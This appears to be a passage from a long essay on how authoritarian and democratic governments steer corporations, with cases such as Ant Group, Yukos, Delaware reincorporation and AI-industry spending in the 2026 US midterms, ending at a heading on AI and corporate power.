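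The reform probably could not have changed much by itself. The state still set prices, so a high profit might mean only that an official had set a generous price. The state also still allocated most equipment and materials. An enterprise that had saved enough to buy a machine needed permission to get one, as Degussa did in 1939. And the ministries could still raise targets, so a manager who used the new freedom well could expect a harder plan.

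### When is a firm part of the state?

Large private firms in Nazi Germany could decide much more for themselves than Soviet enterprises could. They could decline some projects, negotiate the terms of others and prepare for business after the war. Soviet managers could bargain over quantities, costs and product design, but they could not, for example, switch a pump factory to a more profitable product.

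The gap between firms under totalitarian rule and firms elsewhere is smaller when we compare the range of options they had. With state guarantees, IG Farben could build plants that no bank would have financed, and a Soviet ministry could pour resources into a single factory for years. The Nazi and Soviet systems both made some very large projects possible but ruled out many ordinary ones.

Soviet enterprises and German companies under the Nazis differed most in the kind of security they had. A Soviet enterprise hardly ever had to fear bankruptcy, but it could not rely on keeping the gains from a good year. A German company could usually keep its property and some of its profit, as long as its owners were not Jewish and the regime did not want something it had. The people in charge were often less safe than the organisations they ran. The Nazi regime removed a number of chief executives, and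 Stalin's regime shot many managers or sent them to labour camps.

How a firm behaved when the pressure on it changed shows whether it was still separate from the state. From 1942, as defeat became likelier and the mark lost its value, the regime's financial incentives had less and less effect on German firms. Firms that had adopted the state's goals would not have needed the money. Many also returned quickly to commercial business after the war. Hermann Schlosser, for example, chaired Degussa's managing board from 1939 to 1959, apart from a suspension between 1945 and 1949. Most large private companies therefore seem to have remained separate agents that served the regime because it paid and frightened them. Junkers, however, became part of the state once the state held the majority of its shares and decided what its factories made, though it kept its founder's name.

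Pressure on Soviet managers changed in a similar way in the mid-1970s, when planners deliberately set easier targets. Harrison and Kim argue that managers then kept more of their illicit income for themselves and spent less of it on production, and that economic growth slowed. This suggests that managers had been loyal to the plan mainly because they were under pressure to fulfil it. The evidence is indirect, since Harrison and Kim have to judge how demanding the plans were largely from what officials said they believed and intended.

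Even so, the managers' independence did not make the Soviet enterprise an independent company. The state chose its managers and its products, took most of its gains and covered its losses. When the pressure eased, the goals that remained were the managers' own desires for money and a quieter life, and there is little sign that the enterprise had goals of its own. Heads of government departments also hide spare resources and bargain for easier targets, but this doesn't make their departments independent of the government.

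## How do today's authoritarian governments steer private firms?

China and Russia once ran their economies through Soviet-style state enterprises, but both now have large private sectors. China's private firms contribute more than 60% of its GDP and 80% of its urban employment, according to the State Council of China (2025). No ministry gives these firms a yearly plan, so the government needs other ways to influence them.

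### Party branches

The Chinese Communist Party expects any workplace with at least three party members to have a party organisation. *Private Enterprise under Xiconomics* (von Carnap, 2025) reports that in private companies these organisations teach ideology, monitor employees' loyalty and check that the firm follows regulations. Some also help the firm obtain state capital or try to influence executives' decisions. By 2018, the online retailer Alibaba had about 200 party organisations with more than 7,000 members.

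Estimates of how many private firms have a party unit differ widely. Asia Times reports the party's figure of 73% in 2017, whereas MacroPolo (2020), using surveys by a party-led business federation, found fewer than half. Part of the gap may come from joint branches, which cover several firms that each have too few party members for their own branch. The figure for the 500 largest private firms, more than 92%, is less in doubt.

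A branch that organises lectures is a long way from one that can overrule the board, and the counts do not distinguish between them.

### Small shareholdings with special rights

A golden share is a small stake that gives its holder much more control than its size normally would. Britain used such shares in the 1980s to keep a veto over companies it had privatised. In China, the buyer is usually an entity under a fund set up by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, and the stake is usually 1%.

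The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023) reports that a state investor bought 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary in January 2023 to tighten control over content on Alibaba's video site and web browser. The subsidiary also appointed a new director with the same name as an official at the regulator. Guidance from 2016 had advised state investors to ask for at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content. A 1% stake in the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, came with one of three board seats. These stakes can also include a veto over important decisions, according to Angela Zhang, a legal scholar quoted in Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*.

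The state buys into the operating company, where ordinary investors often own nothing. According to the 2025 annual report of Weibo, a social media company, people who buy its shares in New York or Hong Kong own part of a Cayman Islands holding company, which controls Weibo's main Chinese operating companies only through contracts. Four employees hold 99% of one of these operating companies, and the remaining 1% belongs to what the report calls a "third-party minority stake holder". Oman Observer's *China's golden tech grab* says an entity owned by the regulator's fund bought that 1%.

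The fund has invested in more than 40 technology firms, apparently mostly without special rights. Other state investors hold ordinary shares. Global Finance's *Parsing State Ownership In China* finds that bodies answerable to the central government hold minority stakes in nearly a quarter of private listed companies. One of them, China Securities Finance, bought shares across the market to stop the 2015 crash. Lin and Puchniak, in *Institutional Investors in China*, argue that legal scholars have largely overlooked the party's role in designing and controlling such investors. But an investor that bought shares to support their price may have no interest in running the company, so the number of state stakes is a poor measure of state control.

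### Summonses and selective enforcement

Officials can also steer a firm by calling its executives to a meeting. *Beyond Ownership* (Milhaupt and Zheng, 2015) describes how China's economic planning agency did this with cooking oil producers in 2010. The agency had legal authority over the prices of only a few products, and cooking oil was not one of them. It still called the producers in three times, and at one meeting it ordered them to freeze their prices for four months, which they did.

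These "interviews" have become routine for internet companies. Von Carnap counts 1,998 in the first 500 days after a cybersecurity law took effect in 2017, or about four a day. In 2024 there were 11,159, or about 30 a day. Many presumably concerned real breaches of the law, and the totals do not show how often officials asked for something the law did not require.

Firms have good reason to comply even with orders that have no legal force. Suppose officials ask a fertiliser company to freeze its prices, which would cost it 5 million yuan. Like most companies, it has broken some minor rule, and the maximum penalty is 100 million yuan. If refusing the freeze raises the chance of receiving that penalty from 1% to 10%, refusal costs the company 9 million yuan on average, so it freezes its prices without anyone having to threaten it. If it refuses and officials punish it, a court can find nothing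 wrong, because the company did break the rule.

This is one form of discretionary power, a government's ability to act against a particular firm without a published standard or a prior hearing. In the example, a published standard defines the offence, but there is none for choosing which offenders to punish.

It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a firm acted under orders. In the early 2000s, a Chinese trade association staffed by former officials reviewed and approved the export prices of vitamin C. American buyers sued the producers for price-fixing. The producers replied that their government had compelled them to fix prices, and China's Ministry of Commerce supported this claim. A federal court in New York rejected the defence in 2011 because it found no written rule requiring the price-fixing. Milhaupt and Zheng object that the court considered only formal rules and ignored the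 government's ability to impose its wishes without them. After ten more years of litigation, an appeals court sided with the producers.

### Ant Group

The best-known use of these methods was against Ant Group, a payments and lending company founded by Jack Ma, who also founded Alibaba. In the autumn of 2020, Ant was about to raise more than $34 billion by selling shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong, in what would have been the largest share offering in history.

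On 24 October, Ma said in a speech in Shanghai that Chinese banks behaved like pawnshops and that financial regulators were holding back innovation. On 2 November, four regulators summoned him and two other executives. The same day, officials published draft rules that would make online lenders fund at least 30% of any loan they made jointly with a bank. On 3 November, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai exchange suspended the offering, citing the summons and the change in regulation.

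The draft rules addressed a real problem. Ant arranged loans but kept only about 2% of their value on its own books. It collected a fee on each loan, while banks and other investors bore most of the losses if the borrower defaulted, so it had little reason to turn down risky borrowers. The timing of the rules is much harder to defend, since the securities regulator had approved the offering less than two weeks earlier, when it already knew how Ant made its money.

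Ma disappeared from public view for about three months. In December, the competition authority opened an investigation into Alibaba, and in April 2021 it fined the company 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for forbidding merchants to sell on competing platforms. Alibaba accepted the fine and publicly thanked the government. Two days later, Ant agreed to become a financial holding company under the central bank's supervision. In January 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant, reducing his voting rights from more than 50% to about 6%, and in July regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries another 7.1 billion yuan.

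Competition authorities in democracies might well have punished Alibaba too, because its exclusivity rule let it decide where other businesses could sell. But Alibaba had imposed the rule for years without a penalty. After its founder angered the regulators, China's competition authority investigated and fined the company in less than four months. Alibaba did not appeal, whereas Standard Oil fought its case up to the Supreme Court.

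### The easing of 2025

By 2025 China's leaders wanted private firms to invest more. On 17 February Xi Jinping met leading entrepreneurs, including Ma, in Beijing. On 30 April the legislature's standing committee adopted the Private Economy Promotion Law, which took effect on 20 May. RIETI's *China in Transition* presents the law as a response to the disadvantages that private firms face compared with state firms in legislation, administration and the courts.

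Some of its 78 articles deal with specific abuses. Article 67, for example, forbids government bodies and state firms from delaying payments to private firms because of internal procedures, a change of staff or an audit that the contract does not mention. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) explains that private firms seldom sued over late payment because they could lose future business with the state firm. The article makes such lawsuits easier to win, but it does not obviously make state firms more willing to keep buying from companies that sue them.

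NPC Observer's *China's New Private Economy Promotion Law* (2025) criticises the law for lacking concrete ways to hold the government to its duties, and notes that legislators dropped a reporting requirement that might have improved compliance. The law also leaves the party's authority over business intact. Shanghai Municipality (2026), in its rules for applying the law locally, requires all work to promote the private sector to "adhere to the leadership of the Communist Party of China". The law may therefore protect a company from a customer that doesn't pay or a greedy local official, but give it little protection from the national leadership.

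### Does it matter who owns a Chinese company?

Milhaupt and Zheng argue that ownership is a poor guide to how independent a large Chinese firm is. They found that at 95 of the hundred largest private firms, the founder or controller had held a seat in a party-state body, such as a local or national people's congress. Large private firms also received heavy subsidies. The carmaker Geely got $141 million in 2011, equal to more than half of its net profit that year.

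State ownership, however, did not guarantee obedience. In 2010 the agency that holds the government's shares in the largest state firms ordered 78 of them to leave the property business. Nearly three years later, fewer than a quarter had left, and many had expanded.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The congresses have little real power, and a seat may be a reward for building a large company rather than the cause of its growth. Milhaupt and Zheng also cite Du Shuanghua, the owner of Rizhao Steel, who fought a provincial plan to merge it into a state company. They write that the state company completed its purchase of 67% of Rizhao in 2009. But Du appears in their own list of the people behind the hundred largest private firms, drawn from a ranking published in 2013, so he cannot have lost everything.

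Lin and Milhaupt (2021) later tested the argument in *Party Building or Noisy Signaling*. In 2015 the Chinese Communist Party began requiring state firms, but not private ones, to write its role into their corporate charters. A template of ten clauses followed. Some were symbolic, such as a reference to the party's constitution, while others let the party decide certain matters before the board did. If ownership determined everything, all state firms and no private firms would have adopted the clauses. By the end of 2018, about 90% of listed state firms and nearly 6% of listed private firms had adopted at least some of them.

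The gap between 90% and 6% suggests that ownership still matters a good deal for the party's formal role, though Lin and Milhaupt conclude that the line between the two kinds of firm is blurred. The private firms that adopted clauses tended to have politically connected directors or chief executives, and they mostly chose symbolic clauses and left out those that would have given the party a say in management. They could apparently show loyalty without giving up control. Sixth Tone reports that family-run firms tend to view party branches more negatively than other firms do, because a branch may weaken the family's control.

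Charters do not record telephone calls or summonses, and the study ended two years before regulators stopped Ant's share offering. The two papers are compatible if private firms are largely free to decide matters the leadership does not care about. A Chinese company can usually choose its products, prices and staff, but it can't know in advance which of these choices will become political, as the cooking oil producers found in 2010.

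### Yukos and the seizures in Russia

Russia has no equivalent of China's party branches, and its government has relied more on prosecution and confiscation.

Mikhail Khodorkovsky gained control of the oil company Yukos at a very low price in the privatisations of the mid-1990s. By 2003 it was one of Russia's largest oil producers. He funded opposition parties, complained to President Putin about official corruption in a televised meeting, and discussed selling a large stake in Yukos to an American oil company. Police arrested him that October. The tax authorities then demanded more than $20 billion in back taxes and penalties from Yukos, while courts froze assets it could have sold to pay. In December 2004 the government auctioned the company's main production subsidiary. An unknown company that had existed for about two weeks won the auction, and the state oil company Rosneft bought the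 winner a few days later. Yukos went bankrupt in 2006, and Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison.

Two international bodies later examined the case and disagreed about Russia's motive. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2011 that Russia had given Yukos too little time to prepare its defence and had enforced the tax debts disproportionately, but did not find proof that Russia had used the case to destroy the company. An arbitration tribunal in The Hague decided in 2014 that Russia's main aim had been to destroy Yukos and take its assets. It awarded the former majority shareholders more than $50 billion, after deducting a quarter because Yukos had abused tax shelters. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last challenge to the award in October 2025.

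Yukos had avoided taxes, but so had other oil companies, by similar means. Their owners could see that tax avoidance alone did not explain what happened to Khodorkovsky.

Confiscation became far more common after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. A decree of April 2023 let the government put foreign companies' Russian assets under "temporary management". That July it took over the Russian businesses of the food company Danone and the brewer Carlsberg, and put a nephew of the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov in charge of the Danone business.

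Russian owners lost companies too. Prosecutors sued for them, arguing that a privatisation in the 1990s had been illegal, that an owner had been corrupt, or that a strategic business was under foreign control. The state took the car dealer Rolf, whose founder was a former opposition politician living abroad, and in 2025 it took Moscow's Domodedovo airport. The Constitutional Court ruled in October 2024 that no time limit applied to the prosecutors' anti-corruption suits. The Moscow law firm NSP estimated in July 2025 that the state had seized assets worth 3.9 trillion rubles, about $50 billion, in three years. The state sold some of the seized assets, including Rolf, to new private owners. Russia still has many private companies, but keeping one increasingly depends on staying in the state's favour.

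### What is closeness to a ruler worth?

The benefit firms get from political connections is hard to measure, because people who are good at making friends in government may also be good at business. Fisman avoided this problem in *Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (2001) by studying rumours about the health of President Suharto of Indonesia.

A consulting firm in Jakarta had rated the 25 largest Indonesian business groups from 1 to 5 by how much their profits depended on political connections. Groups belonging to Suharto's children received a 5. The 25 groups had 79 companies on the stock exchange. Fisman identified six occasions between 1995 and 1997 when investors heard that Suharto might be ill, and compared how the companies' shares performed.

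Each time, the more dependent companies lost more on average. In July 1996, each additional point on the scale was associated with a further loss of 0.95 percentage points, so companies rated 5 lost about 3.8 points more than those rated 1. The gap was wider when the Indonesian market fell further, which suggests that it grew with investors' alarm about Suharto. This gap did not appear after other bad news, such as when Indonesia floated its currency in August 1997, so dependent companies were not simply riskier.

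A rumour only makes a ruler's departure somewhat more likely. To estimate the full value of connections, Fisman asked investment bankers how far the market would fall if Suharto suddenly died, and the most common answer was 20%. According to his estimates, each extra point on the scale changes a company's return, in percentage points, by

−0.19 + 0.28 × (market return in %)

With a market return of −20%, this comes to about −5.8, so the four points between the bottom and the top of the scale correspond to a difference of about 23 percentage points.

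Fisman acknowledges that this extrapolates far beyond his data, because none of the rumours caused a fall close to 20%. When Suharto lost power in 1998, share prices were not systematically related to the ratings. But that was a poor test, because investors had expected his departure, the currency had collapsed, there were riots, and his successor was an ally.

Faccio (2006), in *Politically Connected Firms*, checked about 20,000 listed companies in 47 countries for large shareholders or top officers with ties to parliament or the government. She found such ties in 541 companies, which made up less than 3% of the sample but nearly 8% of its stock market value. When a new connection became public, the company's value rose significantly on average if a businessperson had entered politics, but not if a politician had joined the board.

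Political connections were more common in countries with more corruption and more barriers to foreign investment, but also in countries with more transparent political systems. The last result may only reflect that connections are easier to find there. The data omit secret connections, such as a minister's hidden business partner, so the study probably undercounts connections most where they matter most. Connections also occur in democracies, which made up many of the 47 countries.

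Politically connected firms do not seem to be better run than other firms. *Differences between Politically Connected and Nonconnected Firms* (Faccio, 2010) found that connected firms had larger market shares and more debt, but worse accounting results. *Political Connections and Corporate Bailouts* (Faccio, Masulis and McConnell, 2006) found that governments were more likely to rescue connected firms, and that the connected firms they rescued later performed worse than other rescued firms. These findings don't prove that connections make firms inefficient, because companies already in trouble may seek connections for relief, as Faccio suggested in *Vanderbilt study shows strong ties between companies and politicians worldwide* (Vanderbilt University, 2003).

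### Power on condition of obedience

Firms may also perform badly because of what they have to give in return for their privileges. Desai and Olofsgård (2011), in *The Costs of Political Influence*, tested this with surveys of about 8,000 firms in 40 developing countries. Influential firms faced fewer administrative obstacles, could charge higher prices and borrowed more easily. In return, they employed more people than they needed and paid more tax. They also performed worse than firms without influence.

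Suppose a ministry gives one company the only licence to import fertiliser. The licence is worth 50 million a year because farmers have to pay whatever the company asks. The ministry then tells the company to keep open a factory that loses 20 million a year, and the company agrees because it could lose the licence if it refused. It would agree to anything that cost less than 50 million a year, so a larger privilege gives the ministry more control. A company that earned the same profit through better technology could refuse more easily, unless the government could seize the technology or the company itself, as Russia did with Yukos.

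A favoured company is thus much like one under sultanism, with many options and great power over others but little security. It has more self-direction than a Soviet enterprise had, because its rulers usually leave it alone. But it has to guess what they would object to, and it may give up plans that nobody has forbidden.

Even an obedient company is at risk, because it has to obey the right people, and they can change. Du Shuanghua had held political posts in his native Hebei, but apparently none in Shandong, the province whose government wanted to merge his steel company. *Does Democratization Promote Competition* used manufacturing data from Indonesia and found that firms connected to Suharto lost substantial market share after he resigned.

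## Can a corporation choose or change its setting?

A company that dislikes the rules can sometimes move to a place with different ones. It can also spend money to change them, or it may matter so much to the local economy that officials avoid offending it. Companies in democracies partly determine their own setting in all three ways.

### Moving the legal address

An American company can change the law that governs its directors by registering in another state, without moving its operations. The law of the state where it is registered governs how its directors and shareholders treat one another, wherever it does business. When New Jersey tightened its corporate law in 1913, companies began to register in Delaware instead. About two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies are now registered there, and Delaware gets more than a quarter of its state revenue from company fees and taxes.

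In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled Tesla chief Elon Musk's pay package, worth about $56 billion, in a case brought by a shareholder who owned nine shares. Tesla moved its registration to Texas that June. In May 2025 Texas passed a law that lets listed companies bar shareholders from suing on the company's behalf unless they hold at least 3% of the shares, and Tesla adopted the limit within days. Tesla was worth about $1 trillion, so shareholders now needed a combined stake of about $30 billion to bring such a case. Nevada competes for the same companies with a law that makes directors liable for little except fraud, intentional misconduct and knowing breaches of the law. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz moved its registration there in July 2025 and urged start-ups to consider leaving Delaware too.

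Delaware responded in March 2025 with a law that makes it harder to challenge deals between a company and its controlling shareholder. The governor signed it five weeks after legislators introduced the bill. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the law in February 2026, two months after restoring Musk's pay. Few large companies had left by then, so the law seems to have changed more because of feared departures than actual ones.

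Legal scholars have argued for decades about whether this competition hurts shareholders. Cary (1974), in *Federalism and Corporate Law*, called it a race to the bottom, in which states sell managers the freedom to mistreat shareholders. Winter (1977) replied that investors would pay less for shares in a company whose managers could cheat them, so managers have a reason to choose law that protects shareholders. The evidence is mixed. Daines (2001) found that Delaware companies were worth more than similar companies elsewhere between 1981 and 1996, but Subramanian (2004) found that the advantage had since disappeared.

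Both sides of this argument are about shareholders. Registering in Texas gives Tesla's directors more autonomy and more protection from investor lawsuits, but California employment law still covers its workers in California. Tesla would have to move those jobs out of the state to escape that law.

### Moving the profits

Taxes on profits are easier to escape. Suppose a fertiliser company makes $100 million in profit a year in a country that taxes profits at 25%. It sells its patents to a subsidiary in a country with a 5% rate and pays that subsidiary $80 million a year to use them. Without moving its factory or staff, it now owes $5 million on the $20 million of profit left at home and $4 million abroad, a total of $9 million instead of $25 million.

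*The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2023) estimates that multinational companies shift to tax havens 36% of the profits they earn outside their headquarters country. The estimate compares how much profit foreign-owned and local companies make per dollar of wages. The two are similar in most countries, but in havens foreign-owned companies make far more, about $8 in Ireland. If local companies in a haven make 40 cents per dollar of wages, and foreign-owned companies pay $10 billion in wages and report $80 billion in profit, the method counts the profit above the local rate, $76 billion, as shifted.

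Some of that excess may be real, because the foreign companies in Ireland include many drug and software makers that need few workers. Blouin and Robinson also showed in 2020 that some American statistics count the same foreign income twice, which had inflated several other estimates of profit shifting. The exact share due to shifting is therefore uncertain, but the gap in Ireland would be hard to explain without a good deal of it.

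In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, which would make tax havens much less useful. The United States then threatened to retaliate with its own taxes, and in January 2026 the other countries agreed to exempt corporate groups with American parent companies from the main parts of the scheme. Those groups gained more from their government's influence than they could have by moving.

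### Rules that follow the customer

Relocating does little to help a company avoid a rule that applies wherever its customers are. A company that moves its headquarters to Texas must still follow EU rules to sell to the EU's 450 million consumers. Bradford (2020), in *The Brussels Effect*, argues that this lets the European Union regulate companies all over the world. The EU has a large market, agencies able to enforce detailed rules, and a preference for strict ones. It also tends to regulate products sold to consumers, who are less likely than capital to move elsewhere.

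These conditions explain why a company obeys EU rules in Europe. It also obeys them elsewhere when that costs less than making a separate version for other markets. Suppose an EU limit on cadmium, a toxic metal, adds $10 to the cost of a tonne of fertiliser, and a separate production line for other markets would cost $2 million a year. A company that sells 100,000 tonnes a year outside Europe would apply the limit everywhere, because doing so would cost $1 million a year. A company that sells 500,000 tonnes would build the second line, because applying the limit everywhere would cost $5 million.

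Apple put the EU's standard charging socket on iPhones worldwide in 2023, because making different hardware for each region would have been expensive. When another EU law required it to allow rival app stores in 2024, it at first did so only in Europe, because software can behave differently depending on where the user lives. The Brussels effect, in which companies apply EU rules worldwide, may therefore be weaker for AI services than for physical goods, unless a rule concerns how a company trains a model that it then offers everywhere.

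### Paying for influence

A company that stays can try to change the rules. *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (Stigler, 1971) argues that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit. A state can keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes, or fix prices, and an industry will offer votes and money in return. Suppose a licensing rule costs each of 100,000 farmers $10 a year and brings five fertiliser companies $200,000 each. Each company gains enough to hire a lobbyist, while no farmer will travel to the capital over $10. Economists call the result regulatory capture.

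One of Stigler's tests used American states' truck weight limits from the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks and where trucking threatened the railroads less. In a better-known example, the federal Civil Aeronautics Board did not let a single new company join the major long-distance airlines from 1938 to 1978.

But in 1978 Congress ended the controls on fares and routes, although most of the big airlines objected. Stigler's theory doesn't easily explain why Congress would deregulate an industry that controlled its regulator. Peltzman (1976) had already revised the theory by assuming that politicians also want consumers' votes, so they give an industry only part of what it asks for. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) object that many scholars infer capture from rules that benefit an industry, even though such rules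 may also benefit the public. They ask for evidence that the industry intended to change the policy in its favour and that its efforts moved the policy away from the public interest.

Studies of lobbying disagree for a similar reason. In 2004 Congress let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009) calculated that the companies that had lobbied for this saved $220 for every dollar they spent on lobbying. That figure overstates the return on lobbying if Congress would have passed the law anyway. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 randomly chosen issues and found that the better-funded side won only slightly more often. On most issues nothing changed for years, which suits companies that benefit from the existing law. Those companies may need lobbyists mainly to prevent change.

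### Being needed

*Politics and Markets* (Lindblom, 1977) describes a political advantage that business would have even if nobody lobbied. In a market economy, private companies decide how much to invest and whom to employ. Governments cannot order them to invest, yet voters punish governments when jobs disappear. Officials therefore consider how business will react before they propose a tax or a safety rule. This is called structural power, and a company may exercise it without knowing that officials were considering a rule.

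Structural power is weaker than this suggests. *Fluctuating Fortunes* (Vogel 1989) shows that American business lost repeatedly around 1970, when Congress passed strict laws on clean air and safety at work. Companies supplied most of the jobs then too, so their importance to the economy cannot by itself explain when they win.

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2011) compared the politics of hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and found that organised managers usually got the rules they wanted. He argues that companies have the most influence when the public isn't paying attention. Few voters care about takeover rules, so politicians gain nothing by learning the subject and leave it to experts, who mostly work for companies. Managers had much less control over the politics of executive pay, which made voters angry.

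A corporation's ability to leave a country also affects its power. Culpepper and Reinke (2014) compared the British and American bank rescues of 2008. The American government made its healthiest banks accept public capital along with the weak ones, and eventually made a profit. HSBC, the strongest British bank, refused to take part, and the British government was left with the weak banks and a loss. Both countries needed their banks, but HSBC was better able to refuse because it earned most of its money outside Britain, whereas the American banks depended on their home market and its regulators.

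### Governments that want strong companies

The officials Lindblom describes tolerate corporate power because they need jobs, but some governments want their companies to be powerful. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) draws on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who describe how states turn corporate networks into instruments of national power. The United States preferred to leave the internet to private firms, most of them American, rather than work with other states to regulate it, and gained an unrivalled ability to monitor what passed through it.

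Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, turn this into a framework for AI companies. They object to treating power as a fixed quantity that a state gains whenever a company loses it, and they sort interactions into four groups:

| | Strengthens the other side | Weakens the other side |
|---|---|---|
| What states do | Subsidise research, give firms priority access to chips and electricity | Bring antitrust cases, require audits, cut firms off from public infrastructure |
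| What companies do | Supply surveillance and military tools, raise economic output | Withhold technical details, threaten to relocate |

Their example of dependence is Singapore, where the technology industry produced 17.7% of GDP in 2024. A government in that position may hesitate to regulate a company that could leave.

The framework is useful mainly as a reminder to look at all four cells. It cannot show which side is gaining power, and Singh and Reuel acknowledge that they have no quantitative measure of it. They suggest comparing an AI company's revenue with a country's GDP, but this would not help much. Revenue includes what a company pays its suppliers, which GDP leaves out, and a small country can still arrest a rich company's local managers. The framework also records only the immediate effect of each action. Buying surveillance software from a company strengthens a government at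 once, but the government may later find that it cannot govern without the supplier. The supplier may gain a guaranteed income but lose the freedom to choose other customers.

### AI companies in the 2026 elections

The American midterm elections of November 2026 tested whether AI companies and their investors could buy a better setting. Since *Citizens United* and a related ruling in 2010, committees called super PACs have been able to raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) puts AI super PAC spending at $79 million across 68 seats in Congress.

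The industry's political donors disagreed about how AI should be regulated. The largest network, Leading the Future, received $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. It wanted light regulation and a single national law that would override state AI laws. As Stan (2026) explains in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, its supporters argue that 50 sets of state rules would slow development and help China. A rival network, Public First, wanted stronger safeguards. Its backers included Anthropic and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Sledge (2026) in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Amodei gave $1 million himself, and Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the network on condition that none of the money went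 to elections.

Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, uses a different tracker and finds total spending of $72.3 million. Groups favouring light regulation spent $27.9 million of this, and their opponents spent the other $44.4 million.

The table lists some of the main contests. The figures come from Sataua, except those for Colorado, which come from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

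| Contest | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future and an allied group: $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint | Flint lost |
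| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz. Public First: $857,000 for his opponent | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |

Leading the Future opposed Bores because he had co-written New York's AI safety law, and his primary defeat was the network's biggest success. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. After that primary, the network mostly avoided close races. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

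A donor can build an impressive record without affecting any outcomes by backing candidates in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this for the cryptocurrency industry's main donor network, which reported winning 92% of its races. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

The election results are limited evidence of voters' views on AI. Democrats won by a wide margin, and most of the Republicans AI money supported in close races lost, whichever network spent it. Tomorrow Together, a group that backs AI regulation, won all six of its races, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, consider it unclear how much AI affected the vote for Congress. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, though larger shares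 said the same of other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. Local ballots on data centres are clearer evidence of voters' views on AI, since they concerned little else. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

Culpepper's account fits much of this. *The AI Election* (2026), by the campaign group Tech Oversight, counts 136 races in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements about holding technology companies to account, compared with two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. In South Carolina the industry's money became a campaign issue, and Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Technology companies did much better where fewer people were watching. Wolffe (2026), in *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races*,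 describes two groups, funded mainly by Meta, Google and two wealthy investors, that spent $41 million on California's legislative races. Almost all of their favoured candidates won. Another possible explanation is that many of these contests were between two Democrats, so voters could not rely on the party label and may have depended more on advertising.

Staff can also limit what a company's leaders do, including with their money. Reis argues that AI researchers have bargaining power because they are scarce, and cites the Google employees who pressed the company in 2018 to leave the Pentagon's Project Maven. OpenAI's Brockman withdrew a further $25 million donation to Leading the Future after a backlash from employees, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

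The campaign for a federal override has so far failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Two weeks after the election, Trahan released a version that sets a federal floor instead (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026). A floor lets states pass stricter laws, which Leading the Future had spent its money to prevent. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's super PACs less from now on. He also predicts a strong federal law in early 2027, but that would need President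 Trump's signature.

### Does regulation make companies weaker?

Suppose a researcher ranks 50 countries by how strictly they regulate chemical companies and finds that the companies are weakest where the rules are strictest. Regulation may have weakened the companies, but the same pattern would appear if the rules had no effect and strong companies had blocked strict regulation, or if the strongest companies had moved out of the strict countries.

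A correlation between regulation and corporate power, whether positive or negative, is poor evidence that one caused the other. Congress passed the Sherman Act because companies such as Standard Oil had become powerful, so anyone comparing the two in 1890 would have found strict law and powerful companies together. Before 1978, the same rules that tightly regulated airlines also protected them well.

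A better approach is to study a rule that changed for some companies or workers but not for others nearby, as Lipsitz and Starr did with Oregon's ban on non-competes for hourly workers. This still leaves a problem, because legislators choose whom to cover. If they chose hourly workers because employers cared least about keeping them, a ban covering engineers might have had a different effect, and employers would have fought it harder. In a democracy, the laws researchers can study are mostly ones that companies wanted, tolerated or failed to stop.

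Foreign companies bound by EU rules are a partial exception, since many of them had little say in those rules, and so are companies whose governments leave them no way out. Ant could not get its regulators voted out of office or escape them by registering in another province, and the AI start-up Manus tried and failed to leave China. It is easier to tell how the state affected such companies because they had so little say in what it did.

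## What does AI add to a corporation's power?

Laws, competitors and governments act on a corporation from outside, but AI can change the corporation itself because it does work that companies have always needed people to do.

### Two kinds of artificial agent

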